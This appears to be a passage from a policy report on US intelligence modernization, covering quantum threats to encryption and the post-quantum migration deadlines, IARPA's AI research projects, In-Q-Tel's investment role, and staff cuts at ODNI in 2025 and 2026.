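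A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve keys, which are shorter than RSA keys and now more common. Symmetric ciphers have no similar pattern for it to exploit. The best known general quantum attack on a 256-bit symmetric key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps, too many to be feasible. The NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) therefore keeps the symmetric cipher AES-256 but rules out simply switching to longer RSA keys.

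### How large a machine it would take

Qubits make frequent errors, so a useful machine needs many physical qubits for each reliable logical one. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, cut the estimate to under a million qubits and less than a week. The startup Iceberg Quantum published a design in February 2026 that would need fewer than 100,000.

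Elliptic-curve keys are easier to break. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit key in minutes. A team from Caltech and the startup Oratomic proposed a machine that would use individual atoms as qubits and take a few days.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million |
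| Iceberg Quantum, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 |
| Google, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 |
| Caltech and Oratomic, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 |

The quantum computers that companies and universities had shown by the end of 2025 were much smaller than breaking encryption would require. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits, and Quantinuum's Helios has 98, which are more accurate. Caltech researchers held 6,100 atoms in an array in 2025, about a quarter of the smallest estimate of the number needed, but they did not run a large computation on them. A code-breaking machine would also have to correct its own errors continuously for minutes or days.

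Forecasts of when such a machine will exist vary widely. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, estimated in January 2025 that nobody was likely to break RSA-2048 before 2055 to 2060. According to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Computing is a Long-Term Cybersecurity Risk, But Deserves Immediate Attention*, MITRE acknowledged that some experts thought it could happen by 2035. OMB director Vought wrote in a 2026 memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, that steady advances may produce the machine "in the coming decade". Google said in March 2026 that it aimed to finish moving its own systems to new encryption by 2029. The NSA said in 2024 that it did not know when such a machine would exist.

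MITRE's date now looks too late because it predates the 2025 and 2026 estimates. The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen about 200-fold since 2019. If hardware doubled in size every two years, it would take about 15 years to make the same progress. The estimates can't keep falling that fast, and the designs with the fewest qubits often need connections between qubits that are harder to build. A country that could break RSA-2048 would also have a strong reason to keep it secret, so public evidence could come well after it first broke a key.

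### Harvest now, decrypt later

An adversary can record encrypted messages today and store them until it has a quantum computer. For agencies with long-lived secrets, the danger therefore begins years before the machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the number of years until the new encryption is in place, and *z* the number of years until the machine exists. Some messages will be exposed too early if

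*x* + *y* > *z*

An agency sends its last message under the old encryption in year *y*, and that message must stay secret until year *x* + *y*. The following table assumes that the agency finishes its migration at the end of 2031, so *y* is 5.

| Information | Years of secrecy (*x*) | *x* + *y* | Machine in 2035 (*z* = 9) | Machine in 2060 (*z* = 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patrol's route | 1 | 6 | Safe | Safe |
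| A typical classified report | 25 | 30 | Exposed 21 years too early | Safe |
| The name of a human source | 50 | 55 | Exposed 46 years too early | Exposed 21 years too early |

The secrecy periods are realistic. Many classified records are automatically declassified after 25 years, but agencies can protect the names of human sources for 50 years or longer. Someone who recruits a 30-year-old official today has to think about that official's safety in the 2070s. Agencies therefore have reason to replace the encryption protecting such names soon, even if quantum computers can't break it until the late date MITRE forecasts.

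Moving to quantum-resistant encryption faster protects only messages that agencies have not yet sent. If a quantum computer that can break current encryption arrives in 2035, an adversary that records a message today could read it 16 years before its 25-year secrecy period ends.

MITRE's *Quantum Computing* (2025) described adversaries as already harvesting encrypted American data. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the June order on encryption, described this more cautiously as a risk. Harvesting is very likely, because storage is cheap and spies have long kept messages they couldn't read, but how much it will reveal is less certain. Some classified links use symmetric keys that the NSA supplies in advance, so recordings of them contain no public-key exchange for a quantum computer to attack. Modern connections create a new key each time,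 so an adversary would have to break each key separately. If that took a few days per key, an adversary with one machine could read only about a hundred conversations a year and would have to choose them well, but it could be far less selective if each key took minutes.

### The replacement algorithms

Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers but are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. NIST published the first three standards for these methods in August 2024, after a long public competition. ML-KEM lets two machines agree on a key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures.

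ML-KEM hides its secret in equations with small errors. The equations 2*x* + 3*y* = 13 and *x* + *y* = 5 are easy to solve (*x* = 2, *y* = 3). With hundreds of unknowns and a small unknown error added to each right-hand side, the problem becomes extremely hard. Nobody has found a fast quantum method for solving it. The receiving machine publishes a set of these equations and keeps the solution secret. The sender combines the equations randomly to hide a short value. The receiver uses the solution to remove most of the error and recover the value, and both machines derive the same key from it.

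The NSA allows fewer cryptographic options for national security systems than civilian agencies have. Its list is called the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0).

| Purpose | Required or allowed in CNSA 2.0 | Difference from civilian rules |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data | AES-256 | Civilian agencies may use shorter AES keys |
| Agreeing on a key | ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version | Weaker versions also allowed |
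| Digital signatures | ML-DSA-87, the strongest version | Weaker versions and SLH-DSA also allowed |
| Signing software and firmware | ML-DSA-87, or the older methods LMS and XMSS | Also SLH-DSA |

SLH-DSA relies on different mathematics from ML-DSA, so civilian agencies can use it as a fallback if someone breaks ML-DSA. The NSA excludes SLH-DSA from national security systems. LMS and XMSS offer a similar fallback, but only for signing software and firmware, because the signer has to track every one-time key to avoid using one twice.

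The new methods use larger keys and signatures. An ML-KEM-1024 public key takes 1,568 bytes, compared with 32 for a popular elliptic-curve method. Vought's memo puts ML-DSA signatures at roughly one to two kilobytes, but the version the NSA requires produces signatures of about 4.6 kilobytes. The extra size hardly matters for a laptop, but it can be a serious problem for a tactical radio or an old satellite link.

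Quantum key distribution, which uses the physics of light to share keys, is a different technology despite the similar name. The NSA does not generally consider it practical for national security systems. The Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) bars its use as a security solution because it can introduce new risks. The strategy also phases out most commercial products that rely on keys shared in advance, which the NSA had recommended in 2024 as a better short-term measure than untested new algorithms.

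### Moving one link to the new encryption

Suppose NGA sends satellite images to DIA through an encrypting device at each end. The migration could go as follows.

1. NGA makes an inventory of everything on the link that uses encryption or signatures, including the devices, the certificates that identify them, the administrators' smart cards and the software updates. Automated scanners help, but they may miss an algorithm buried in a supplier's firmware. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, has until 19 March 2027 to publish the minimum contents of a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of the cryptography inside a product.
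2. It sets priorities. Images that must stay secret for decades come before routine ones. Firmware signatures are also urgent, because a device often can't change the method it uses to check updates. If that method is breakable, an attacker with a quantum computer could send the device a forged update.
3. It decides whether to upgrade each device, replace it or retire the service.
4. It buys and tests the new equipment. CISA has published a list of product types that already use or are moving to the new standards, such as cloud services and web software. NGA checks that the longer keys do not slow the link down or make messages too big for it.
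5. It turns on the new algorithms and keeps the old ones for partners who are not ready. Each device chooses the new ones whenever it can.
6. It turns off the old algorithms. Until then, an attacker might trick the devices into using them.

Completing the changeover matters most for digital signatures, which are used to check identity. Stern (2026) explained in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, an NSA presentation, why partial progress helps encryption much more than identity checks. If a share *p* of computers have changed over, and any two are equally likely to communicate, the share of connections with quantum-resistant encryption is *p*². That is only 25 percent when half the computers have changed over, but 98 percent when 99 percent have. In a network of a million computers, though, the remaining 1 percent is still 10,000 computers whose identities an attacker could forge to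 get in.

In Stern's sample schedule, an agency first commits to buying only equipment that supports quantum-resistant cryptography. Two years later it issues quantum-resistant credentials to new devices, and after four years it considers switching off the old identity system. An agency that starts in January 2027 would reach that last stage in 2031, the year of the final deadline, so it has very little room for delay.

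### Using the old and new methods together

In the fifth step, NGA could run a hybrid, which combines an old algorithm with a new one. For key agreement, the two devices create one secret with each algorithm and mix the two secrets into the final key, so an attacker has to break both algorithms.

The best argument for hybrids is that the post-quantum algorithms are new. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition, survived years of scrutiny before researchers broke it in 2022 in about an hour on an ordinary computer. More recently, *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, by the testing company atsec, said that Anthropic's Claude had weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. Neither algorithm is on the NSA's list, but if someone broke ML-KEM the same way, a hybrid link would still be as secure as it is today.

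The NSA does not require hybrids and generally does not want them in working systems. It argues that security products fail more often through mistakes in their code or settings than through broken algorithms, and that a hybrid adds code. Both ends of a connection also have to support the same combination, and agencies would later have to migrate again to remove the old half. The NSA makes an exception for IKEv2, a common method of setting up secure links, because an ML-KEM-1024 key is too large for its first message. The devices first agree on a small key and use it to protect the larger exchange.

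Vought lets civilian agencies choose whether to use hybrids but calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". The extra protection seems worth the trouble for the most sensitive long-lived secrets, at least for key agreement, where a mistake now can't be fixed later. The case is weaker for signatures, which an agency can replace if someone finds a flaw.

### The two orders of 22 June 2026

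President Trump signed two quantum orders on the same day, Executive Order 14412 on encryption and Executive Order 14413 on quantum research and industry. These are the Federal Register numbers, but some early accounts used others. *China Is Stealing Our Secrets Today to Crack Them Tomorrow* (Bean, 2026) called them 14409 and 14411.

Order 14412 directed OMB to require agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods by the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for signatures. Key agreement comes first because an adversary could harvest an encrypted conversation in 2030 and decrypt it with a quantum computer in 2035, when it would be too late to use a forged signature to enter that conversation. The White House also ordered a proposed rule that would require certain contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030.

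OMB had 90 days to issue its guidance and issued it in two days. Vought's memo gave agencies until 22 October to submit migration plans and divided the migration into five phases, with the less important systems due to migrate by 2035.

The White House's Order 14413, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), started an effort to deliver at least one quantum computer for scientific research to an Energy Department facility. It also required an update of the national quantum strategy, as GAO, Congress's watchdog, had recommended in March in *Quantum Computing* (2026).

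### Which deadlines apply to intelligence systems

The deadlines in Order 14412 do not bind national security systems, because the order is carried out through OMB's guidance, and Vought wrote that the guidance does not apply to them. The order's own wording is less clear, since the phrase "excluding National Security Systems" appears only in the clause on reviewing inventories. The next two clauses set deadlines for "all" high-value and high-impact systems and, read alone, could seem to include classified networks.

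CNSS Policy 15 governs them instead. NSPM-12, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), made that policy the commercial encryption standard for all of these systems, unless CNSS replaces it or the NSA director issues interim guidance. The NSA describes three dates in the policy:

- From 1 January 2027, everything new that agencies buy for these systems must comply with CNSA 2.0.
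- By 31 December 2030, agencies must phase out equipment and services that cannot support it.
- By 31 December 2031, they must use it.

Each date has the qualifier "unless otherwise noted", and the NSA can approve exceptions.

Intelligence agencies also have ordinary systems, such as payroll, that fall under other rules. The comparison below shows the main deadlines.

| System | Source of the deadline | End of 2030 | End of 2031 |
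|---|---|---|---|
| Any national security system | CNSS Policy 15 | Remove equipment that can't support the new algorithms | Use the new algorithms |
| Any Department of War system | The department's strategy | Support the new algorithms or be phased out | Use the new algorithms |
| High-value or high-impact ordinary system | Order 14412 and OMB | New key agreement | New signatures |
| Most other ordinary civilian systems | OMB | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline; finish by 2035 |

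An analyst's classified network at NGA therefore falls under the first two rows. A CIA payroll system would fall under the third if a failure could do serious enough harm, and otherwise probably under the fourth.

The rules for national security systems cover every such system, while the civilian rules cover only the most important ones. The national security rules also start earlier, with the purchasing rule.

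Some accounts give later dates. *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, a commentator's guide, lists 2033 as the deadline for cloud services, operating systems and some specialized devices. Those dates match an NSA timetable from 2022. Stern's March 2026 slides give 2031 as the default but allow separate timelines for particular products, so an agency should plan for 2031 unless the NSA has told it otherwise.

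The purchasing rule may be the hardest to meet, because it takes effect within weeks and agencies may not find enough approved products. Commercial security products for these systems normally need approval from the National Information Assurance Partnership, an NSA-run testing program. According to atsec, the program will require new products entering evaluation to meet only the older CNSA 1.0 standard from January 2027, and CNSA 2.0 from January 2028. For a year, the program could therefore accept products for testing that agencies generally may not buy. The commentator's guide also estimates that a separate NIST validation takes about 18 months. A product that entered validation in December 2026 would finish in mid-2028, well after the purchasing rule took effect. Agencies will probably have to rely on exceptions at first.

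Stern said that the Department of War planned to set up a quantum-resistant root for its identity system in 2027, and that the NSA would rewrite all of its product requirements by the end of 2026. No public figures show how many intelligence systems have moved. The 2024 roadmap's target for the community's networks is fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Order 14412 requires the NSA director to report to the president on progress across all national security systems by 19 December 2026 and every year after that, but does not require the reports to be public.

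### The DNI's tasks

The two orders give the DNI seven roles, most of them supporting ones.

| Task | DNI's role | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what better commercial quantum computers mean for national security | Joint lead with the Secretary of War | First report by 22 June 2027, then yearly |
| Update the national quantum strategy | Works with the president's science adviser, who leads | 19 December 2026 |
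| Propose staffing to expand an FBI-led team that protects quantum research from spies | Works with the FBI director, who leads | 21 August 2026 |
| Write a plan to recruit and keep quantum experts | Works with the OPM director, who leads | 20 September 2026 |
| Offer expertise and facilities to the scientific quantum computer effort | One of several contributors | None |
| Encourage other countries to adopt NIST's algorithms | Works with the Secretary of State | None |
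| Find ways to cut the cost of migration | Adviser | None |

It is unconfirmed whether officials met the August and September deadlines.

The yearly report on commercial machines is the most important of these tasks. The White House specifically mentioned the effect on the move to post-quantum cryptography, so the report could become the government's regular check on whether 2031 is soon enough. If the first report concludes that a company could break an elliptic-curve key by 2030, the agencies would have to move their most sensitive links earlier or stop sending some information over them. The DNI could also press for earlier deadlines in CNSS Policy 15 through the IC CIO, who holds the DNI's seat on the committee. But the DNI would need to persuade officials who might have to pay to replace radios and satellites years ahead of schedule.

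## IARPA research projects and the In-Q-Tel investment fund

Most of the modernization effort concerns technology that agencies can already buy. For technology that isn't ready yet, they rely partly on IARPA, which belongs to ODNI, and on In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that works with the CIA. IARPA asked for proposals on five AI projects in April 2026, and none is likely to finish before mid-2027. Gabbard wanted ODNI to take over the CIA's oversight of In-Q-Tel, but she resigned in May, and there is no public sign that the transfer went ahead.

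### How the Emerging Technology Accelerator works

IARPA pays companies and universities for research that could help any of the intelligence agencies. According to its *Our Programs*, IARPA has introduced about 90 research programmes in fields from quantum computing to antennas. One of them, Babel, began in 2011 and developed speech recognition for neglected languages such as Pashto.

IARPA's research programmes usually have several phases and take years. The Emerging Technology Accelerator (ETA) is a faster framework for technology that is closer to working. IARPA's *ETA Proposers Day* (2025) gives the framework's aim as closing "the technical gap between emerging solutions and successful application" in the intelligence community.

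1. IARPA chooses a problem and publishes a description. It presented the five AI projects in January 2026 and formally released them on 29 April.
2. Teams submit a short white paper. The Interior Department, which handles contracts for other agencies, runs the competition with IARPA.
3. The best teams receive an invitation to write a full proposal. According to Sweetspot's *A--DOI-ETA-FY26-30* (2026), a contract-search company's listing, reviewers consider scientific merit, relevance to IARPA's mission and whether the resources are realistic.
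4. The winners sign "other transaction" agreements, which avoid many of the government's usual purchasing rules and so suit startups that have never had a federal contract.
5. They build a prototype in 12 to 18 months, as Govly's *Emerging Technology Accelerator (ETA) Program* (2026) reported, while an independent team tests it.
6. They hand over the software. IARPA prefers unlimited rights to it, so that agencies can use and change it without asking the developer.

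The last step could still fail, because the agreements do not fund turning a prototype into a commercial product. An agency that wants the result has to find money to maintain it, and an agency official has to authorize its use.

The accelerator was due to accept white papers until at least 27 May, so even a one-year project would probably run into the summer of 2027. Whether IARPA has chosen any teams is unconfirmed. IARPA (2026) linked the projects to "ODNI 2.0", Gabbard's plan for reorganizing the office, rather than to the cybersecurity effort ODNI had announced a month earlier.

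### The five AI projects

| Project | Input | Output | Stated measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCADE | Datasheets, diagrams and other technical documents | Recommended electronic components | None in IARPA's summary |
| COSMIC | Commercial satellite images, maps, weather, traffic and other location data | Answers and images for analysts and AI agents | Several target scores |
| DECIPHER | Text and speech in many languages | Likely meanings of slang, jargon and code words | None in IARPA's summary |
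| LocUS | Video clips with sound | The place where someone recorded them | Accuracy over areas from a neighborhood to a continent |
| MOVES | Ordinary video of people moving | Help with diagnosing a few neurological disorders | None in IARPA's summary |

The three tasks in IARPA's *ARCADE* end with choosing a circuit's parts, although its full name refers to circuit design. The software would read tens of thousands of datasheets, store the specifications in a searchable form, and suggest components when an engineer describes what a circuit needs. IARPA also wants it to estimate values between those in the datasheets, which could easily lead to errors. If a datasheet gives a chip's power use at 25°C and 85°C, the software might estimate the figure at 55°C as halfway between the two. Some components don't behave that way, and the engineer could end up with a device that overheats.

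ARCADE is probably also the project that commercial products are most likely to overtake, because general-purpose AI models can already read technical documents. IARPA has to show that ARCADE is more reliable than those models.

DECIPHER's software first finds specialized language in a large collection, then writes a glossary from the available context. It should also detect when a term's meaning changes. According to IARPA's *DECIPHER* (2026), people can change their language quickly to avoid detection, and ordinary search tools miss the new terms.

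Analysts could also use it on a short exchange of text messages, though this is much harder. If two people mention "umbrellas" twice in dry weather, they may mean weapons, or they may sell umbrellas. A model that has to supply a definition could easily pick the more exciting meaning. Showing several possible meanings, with the messages that support each, would be safer than giving a single answer.

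LocUS is meant to locate video clips that lack reliable location data. The pictures alone may show only a plain wall, but a siren or a station announcement in the background could narrow the search to one country. The software would combine visual and audio clues. It could fail if someone had replaced the sound or if a phone had filtered out the background noise. The accuracy needed depends on the task. Locating a clip to within one kilometer would be impressive in a search of a whole continent but not much help in finding a hostage in a city.

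The Sociable's *US spy tech agency IARPA ‘DECIPHER’ program to make sense of new* (2026) warned that the government could use DECIPHER and LocUS on people in the United States. The article offers no evidence of such a plan, but domestic use is plausible because IARPA lists law enforcement among the uses of LocUS. Surveillance law and each agency's rules on information about Americans would have to limit that use.

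MOVES algorithms would detect signs of movement disorders in video shot from awkward angles, where people are fully clothed and sometimes partly hidden. A clinician would make the diagnosis. IARPA's long-term goal is to assess the health of "individuals and populations from open-source data". IARPA did not mention foreign leaders, but an intelligence agency would want to know whether a president who appears on television has Parkinson's disease.

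A tool that works in a clinic could do badly on public video. Clinic patients usually have symptoms already, while most people in public video are healthy, so most of the tool's flags could be false, as with the model that flagged smuggling reports. An old knee injury could cause a false alarm.

### A COSMIC example: building work at an airfield

COSMIC has the most detailed public plan. Satellite companies sell images taken at different times, angles and levels of detail, and commercial AI agents struggle to use them together. IARPA's *Commercial Observation for Spatio-temporal Monitoring for Indications of Change (COSMIC)* (2025) calls for software that combines these images into one continuously updated source. The software is supposed to work with existing AI agents and methods of detecting change, so COSMIC does not call for new ones. IARPA also wants teams to be able to swap in newer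 AI models, which is sensible because the project lasts 18 months.

Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent whether anyone has started building at a foreign airfield. A satellite took a clear photo of bare ground on 1 March. Clouds then covered the airfield, but a radar satellite, which can see through clouds, recorded a new bright shape on 10 March. The next clear photo came on 28 March. COSMIC might handle the question like this:

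1. It lines up the images so that each patch of ground has the same coordinates in all of them.
2. It converts the radar image and the photos into a common form that software can compare.
3. It predicts what a photo on 10 March would have shown, and gives the prediction a confidence score.
4. An existing change detection program compares the images and reports a new building.
5. The agent tells the analyst that construction had probably begun by 10 March, and shows the images.

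With photos alone, the analyst would have waited 27 days after the first image instead of nine.

But the bright shape could have been a row of parked trucks. If the model has learned from other airfields that such shapes are usually hangars, it may draw a hangar in the predicted photo. The change detection program will then find this false hangar. Worse, the agent may cite the radar image and the predicted photo as two pieces of evidence when there is only one. *Commercial Observation for Spatio-Temporal Monitoring for Indications of Change* (Deshpande, 2026) requires bidders to understand such hallucinations, reduce them and flag them with confidence scores. Even if the score is high, the analyst should wait for a real photo before reporting a hangar.

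IARPA's draft targets, which it may still change, would catch some of these problems better than others:

- Predicted images should score 0.95 for similarity to real ones that the testers held back. This could miss what matters most. A truck that covers 200 pixels takes up 0.02 percent of a million-pixel image, so a prediction could leave it out and still score almost perfectly.
- Change detection should improve by 25 percent on the F1 score, which combines the share of real changes found with the share of reported changes that are real. If a program finds 60 of 100 real changes and also reports 40 false ones, its F1 score is 0.60. A 25 percent improvement would raise that to 0.75, equivalent to finding 75 with 25 false reports.
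- The time needed to detect a change should fall by 25 percent.
- Answers to test questions should score 0.95 for accuracy. If that means 19 right answers out of 20 and the errors are independent, a report that relies on ten answers has about a 60 percent chance of getting all ten right.

The testers need questions with known answers, which rules out some that analysts care about. One of Deshpande's examples was the number of tanks in Ukraine, since satellite images show only the tanks that are in view.

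An independent team will test the software every three months on data the developers haven't seen, with no human operator assisting the software. The team will use AI to design the tests and judge the results, which is fast but could miss mistakes that the testing AI and the software both tend to make. IARPA plans to pass promising versions to other agencies throughout the project.

### A marketplace of five-minute videos

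IARPA has since opened a quicker route for products from outside its own projects. Since 1 August 2026, companies, universities and individuals have been able to submit a video of up to five minutes and five slides to its Solutions Marketplace. Experts assess each month's entries, normally within 30 days. Agencies can then negotiate with any supplier whose entry passes, without holding a new competition (IARPA, 2026). IARPA planned to let government users start searching the first entries in September.

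This was a genuine August launch within ODNI, though Host's article that month did not mention it.

Passing the marketplace's review means much less than passing the accelerator's, because the experts judge a pitch and nobody has to test the product. Even an early research idea can pass. Applicants state on the form whether their product already has an authorization to operate, but the marketplace does not grant one, so a quick purchase could still lead to a long security review.

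The list of wanted products shows unusually frankly what spies need. It includes tools for identifying a text's author from its style and for writing text that nobody can trace to its author.

### How In-Q-Tel invests

In-Q-Tel has worked with the national security agencies since 1999. It looks for young companies whose products could help the agencies, though the products often need changes first. The government funds most of its work, and because it is a nonprofit, it has no owners to collect profits from its investments.

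Suppose a startup sells software that transcribes calls for banks, and an intelligence agency wants to use it to transcribe a rare dialect on a network with no internet connection. In-Q-Tel checks the technology and the company, then typically buys a small stake alongside private investors. It also pays for a work programme in which the startup adds the dialect and makes the software run offline. The agency tries the result and can buy it under an ordinary contract. The startup keeps its banking customers, who help fund future improvements.

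In-Q-Tel's approach works only if the product also has a commercial market. IARPA's approach is better for problems that few private customers would pay to solve.

In-Q-Tel has backed Palantir, which makes data analysis software, Recorded Future, which tracks cyber threats, and Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons. Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026) reported hundreds of other investments, including the radar satellite company ICEYE. A few famous successes show that In-Q-Tel can spot good companies, but not how many of the companies' products ended up in daily use at an agency.

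Steve Bowsher, In-Q-Tel's chief executive, told Axios in May that the fund would make fewer, larger investments in areas such as autonomy, military logistics and critical infrastructure. About a dozen of its roughly 180 employees left or lost their jobs in the change. Defense technology companies have plenty of private money. Deals in the sector totaled nearly $9.5 billion worldwide in 2025, or about $33 million each. In-Q-Tel's most valuable contribution to these companies may now be its knowledge of what the agencies need.

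### The plan to move In-Q-Tel from the CIA to ODNI

Politico revealed Gabbard's plan in March 2026. Its supporters argued that ODNI would direct In-Q-Tel toward the needs of the whole community, while the CIA was likely to put its own needs first. Defense One noted that the move could also help ODNI see how new technology spreads among the agencies, which would help with its job of setting common standards.

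The CIA and other opponents warned that the move could disrupt In-Q-Tel's independence. Host reported that opponents also thought the existing arrangement served national security best.

The argument for serving all agencies is reasonable, but In-Q-Tel already works with partners across the government and consulted defense, intelligence and homeland security officials about its new strategy. Supporters would need to show that other agencies are missing out, for example with figures on whose problems the investments address, but no such figures are public.

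The independence argument is also incomplete, since In-Q-Tel would answer to a government office either way. The more practical worry is continuity, because an investment can take years to produce anything useful and ODNI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. When Gabbard resigned on 22 May, President Trump named Lukas acting director (Axios, *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as director of national intelligence*, 2026). By late July the acting director was Bill Pulte, whom Clayton replaced (DiMolfetta, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director*, 2026). The CIA also has officers who can test a product in the field, while ODNI would mostly have to pass on other agencies' requests.

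The plan lost its main sponsor when Gabbard left. Axios described a months-long feud between her office and the CIA, which would not have helped a transfer. Host's August article described the takeover strategy as final but did not report that ODNI had carried it out.

The best later evidence suggests that the CIA kept its role. On 2 October the Department of War announced a partnership with the CIA and In-Q-Tel, described in *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026). In-Q-Tel will search for and vet technology in six areas, including AI, quantum technology and hypersonic weapons, and the department wants prototypes in field trials within 12 months. The announcement did not mention ODNI. If ODNI had taken over by then, the department would probably have named it as a partner, though a quiet transfer or a later one remains possible.

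The agreement also weakens the case for moving In-Q-Tel at all. It gave the department access to In-Q-Tel's scouting and its companies, and other agencies could presumably sign similar agreements while the CIA stays in charge of the fund.

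## Who carries out the effort

ODNI writes common rules for the intelligence community and runs a few shared services, but the agencies own most of the systems, employ most of the staff and hold most of the contracts. ODNI has lost about half its staff since January 2025. In June 2026 the president gave it a long list of new technology assignments and also told its incoming acting director to shrink the office. The CIA and the NSA have been reorganizing their own technology work, apparently without direction from ODNI.

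### Who does which part of the work

| Work | Who sets the common rules | Who does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | CNSS and the OMB director, the DNI | Each agency, under its chief AI officer |
| Approving software | CNSS, the DNI | Each agency's authorizing officials, who also supply the records for ODNI's repository |
| Top-secret commercial cloud | The DNI, CNSS | The CIA and five vendors |
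| JWICS, the top-secret network | The DNI, CNSS | DIA |
| Warnings about intruders | ODNI | A center that ODNI and DIA run together |
| Replacing encryption | CNSS, the NSA | Every agency that owns a system |
| High-risk research | ODNI, through IARPA | Companies and universities |

The warnings are the only part of the effort where ODNI's own staff do a large share of the daily work, and they share that job with DIA. Leaving the other daily work largely to the agencies mostly makes sense, because an agency's engineers know its systems much better than anyone at ODNI does. But the people who have to pay for a standard and explain any outage it causes are not the people who wrote it, and they can usually find a reason to delay adopting it.

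### How one agency can delay a standard or speed it up

Suppose that in January 2027 ODNI orders every agency to put labels that software can read on all its documents by 30 September 2028. Zero trust depends on such labels. An agency that dislikes the order doesn't have to refuse it. It could do the following instead, with invented figures:

1. It spends six months writing its own policy to match the standard.
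2. Its contractor wants extra money to change the document system, so the agency decides to wait until the contract ends in 2029.
3. It asks for funds to label its old documents. The White House normally sends Congress its budget request in early February, so a January order comes too late for the fiscal 2028 request. Fiscal 2029 begins on 1 October 2028, the day after the deadline.
4. Its staff label new documents by hand. If the agency has 50 million old documents and writes 2 million a year, it can truthfully report after a year of this that all its new documents have labels, although 96 percent of the total do not.

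An official could defend every one of these steps. The IC CIO can refuse to approve a new document system that doesn't handle labels, but this agency won't buy one until 2029. The DNI can complain to the head of the agency or to the White House, but probably won't want to use much goodwill on document labels. In a similar case at the Pentagon, Defense Logistics Agency officials kept security records out of a shared repository because they thought nobody else would need them.

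One agency can also speed up the effort for the others. DIA already inspects the agencies that connect to JWICS. If its inspectors started checking for labels, the agencies would have a reason to add them before the next inspection. NGA could write labeling software and give it to the other 17 organizations, so they would not each need a contract.

The 18 organizations form 153 pairs that might share documents. One slow agency affects 17 of those pairs, or 11 percent, but the damage depends on which agency it is. Analysts elsewhere may barely notice a delay at the Coast Guard's small intelligence office, while a delay at the NSA would remove much of the benefit because its reports go to many other agencies. ODNI would therefore do better to press the largest producers first than to treat all 18 equally.

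### The cuts at ODNI in 2025 and 2026

Gabbard announced the reorganization called ODNI 2.0 on 20 August 2025. By then the office had shrunk by about a quarter, from slightly under 2,000 people to around 1,500, according to Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025). Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) quoted a senior official who described closing the office as "a very open question", but Gabbard's review found that it still had an important role.

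Reports differ on the size of ODNI's planned staff cut. MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* described a goal of cutting nearly 50 percent of staff by the end of September 2025. CBS News' *Gabbard cutting Director of National Intelligence staff by roughly 40%* reported a target of around 1,300 employees, which would be 35 percent fewer than 2,000.

Gabbard's office also estimated that the cuts would save about $700 million a year. If they removed 700 jobs, the savings would be $1 million per job, so most of the money would have to come from something other than pay, such as contracts. Many of the officers who left were on loan from other agencies. Sending a CIA officer back to the CIA makes ODNI smaller, but the government still employs the officer.

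ODNI 2.0 also scaled back three specialist centers, including the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. Their core functions were to move within ODNI to the Mission Integration Directorate and the National Intelligence Council, which writes the community's most authoritative assessments.

Gabbard left in mid-June 2026. Trump had first named Lukas, her deputy, to take over temporarily, but in early June he chose Bill Pulte, a federal mortgage regulator with no intelligence experience, as acting director. ABC News' *Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say* (2026) reported that Trump wrote he had asked Pulte to "execute the immediate and needed downsizing of the office". Pulte started on 19 June and within days dismissed six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*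 (2026) cited a source who said these people had no tasks or only outdated ones.

On 28 July, hours before the Senate voted on his successor, Pulte announced a fifth and "near final" round of dismissals and a staff reduction of about 30 percent. He did not disclose how many people this affected, according to DiMolfetta's *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026). Sakellariadis and Svirnovskiy wrote in *Pulte boasts about dramatic ODNI cuts* (2026) that the reduction could mean more than 300 jobs, depending on the starting point.

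Pulte measured the cut "from Weeks Ago", so the 30 percent probably covers all five rounds. If he started from the 1,300 people who remained when Gabbard left, he removed about 390 and left about 910. That estimate fits a later NBC News report, relayed in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026), that the office had fewer than 1,000 employees by early November.

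The exact size of ODNI's workforce is classified, so all of these figures come from officials, congressional aides or unnamed sources.

| Date | Approximate staff | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2,000 | ODNI official, congressional aides |
| Mid-August 2025 | 1,500 | ODNI official |
| Mid-June 2026 | 1,300 | Congressional aides |
| Late July 2026, before the fifth round | A little over 1,000 | Congressional aides |
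| Early November 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | People who spoke to NBC News |

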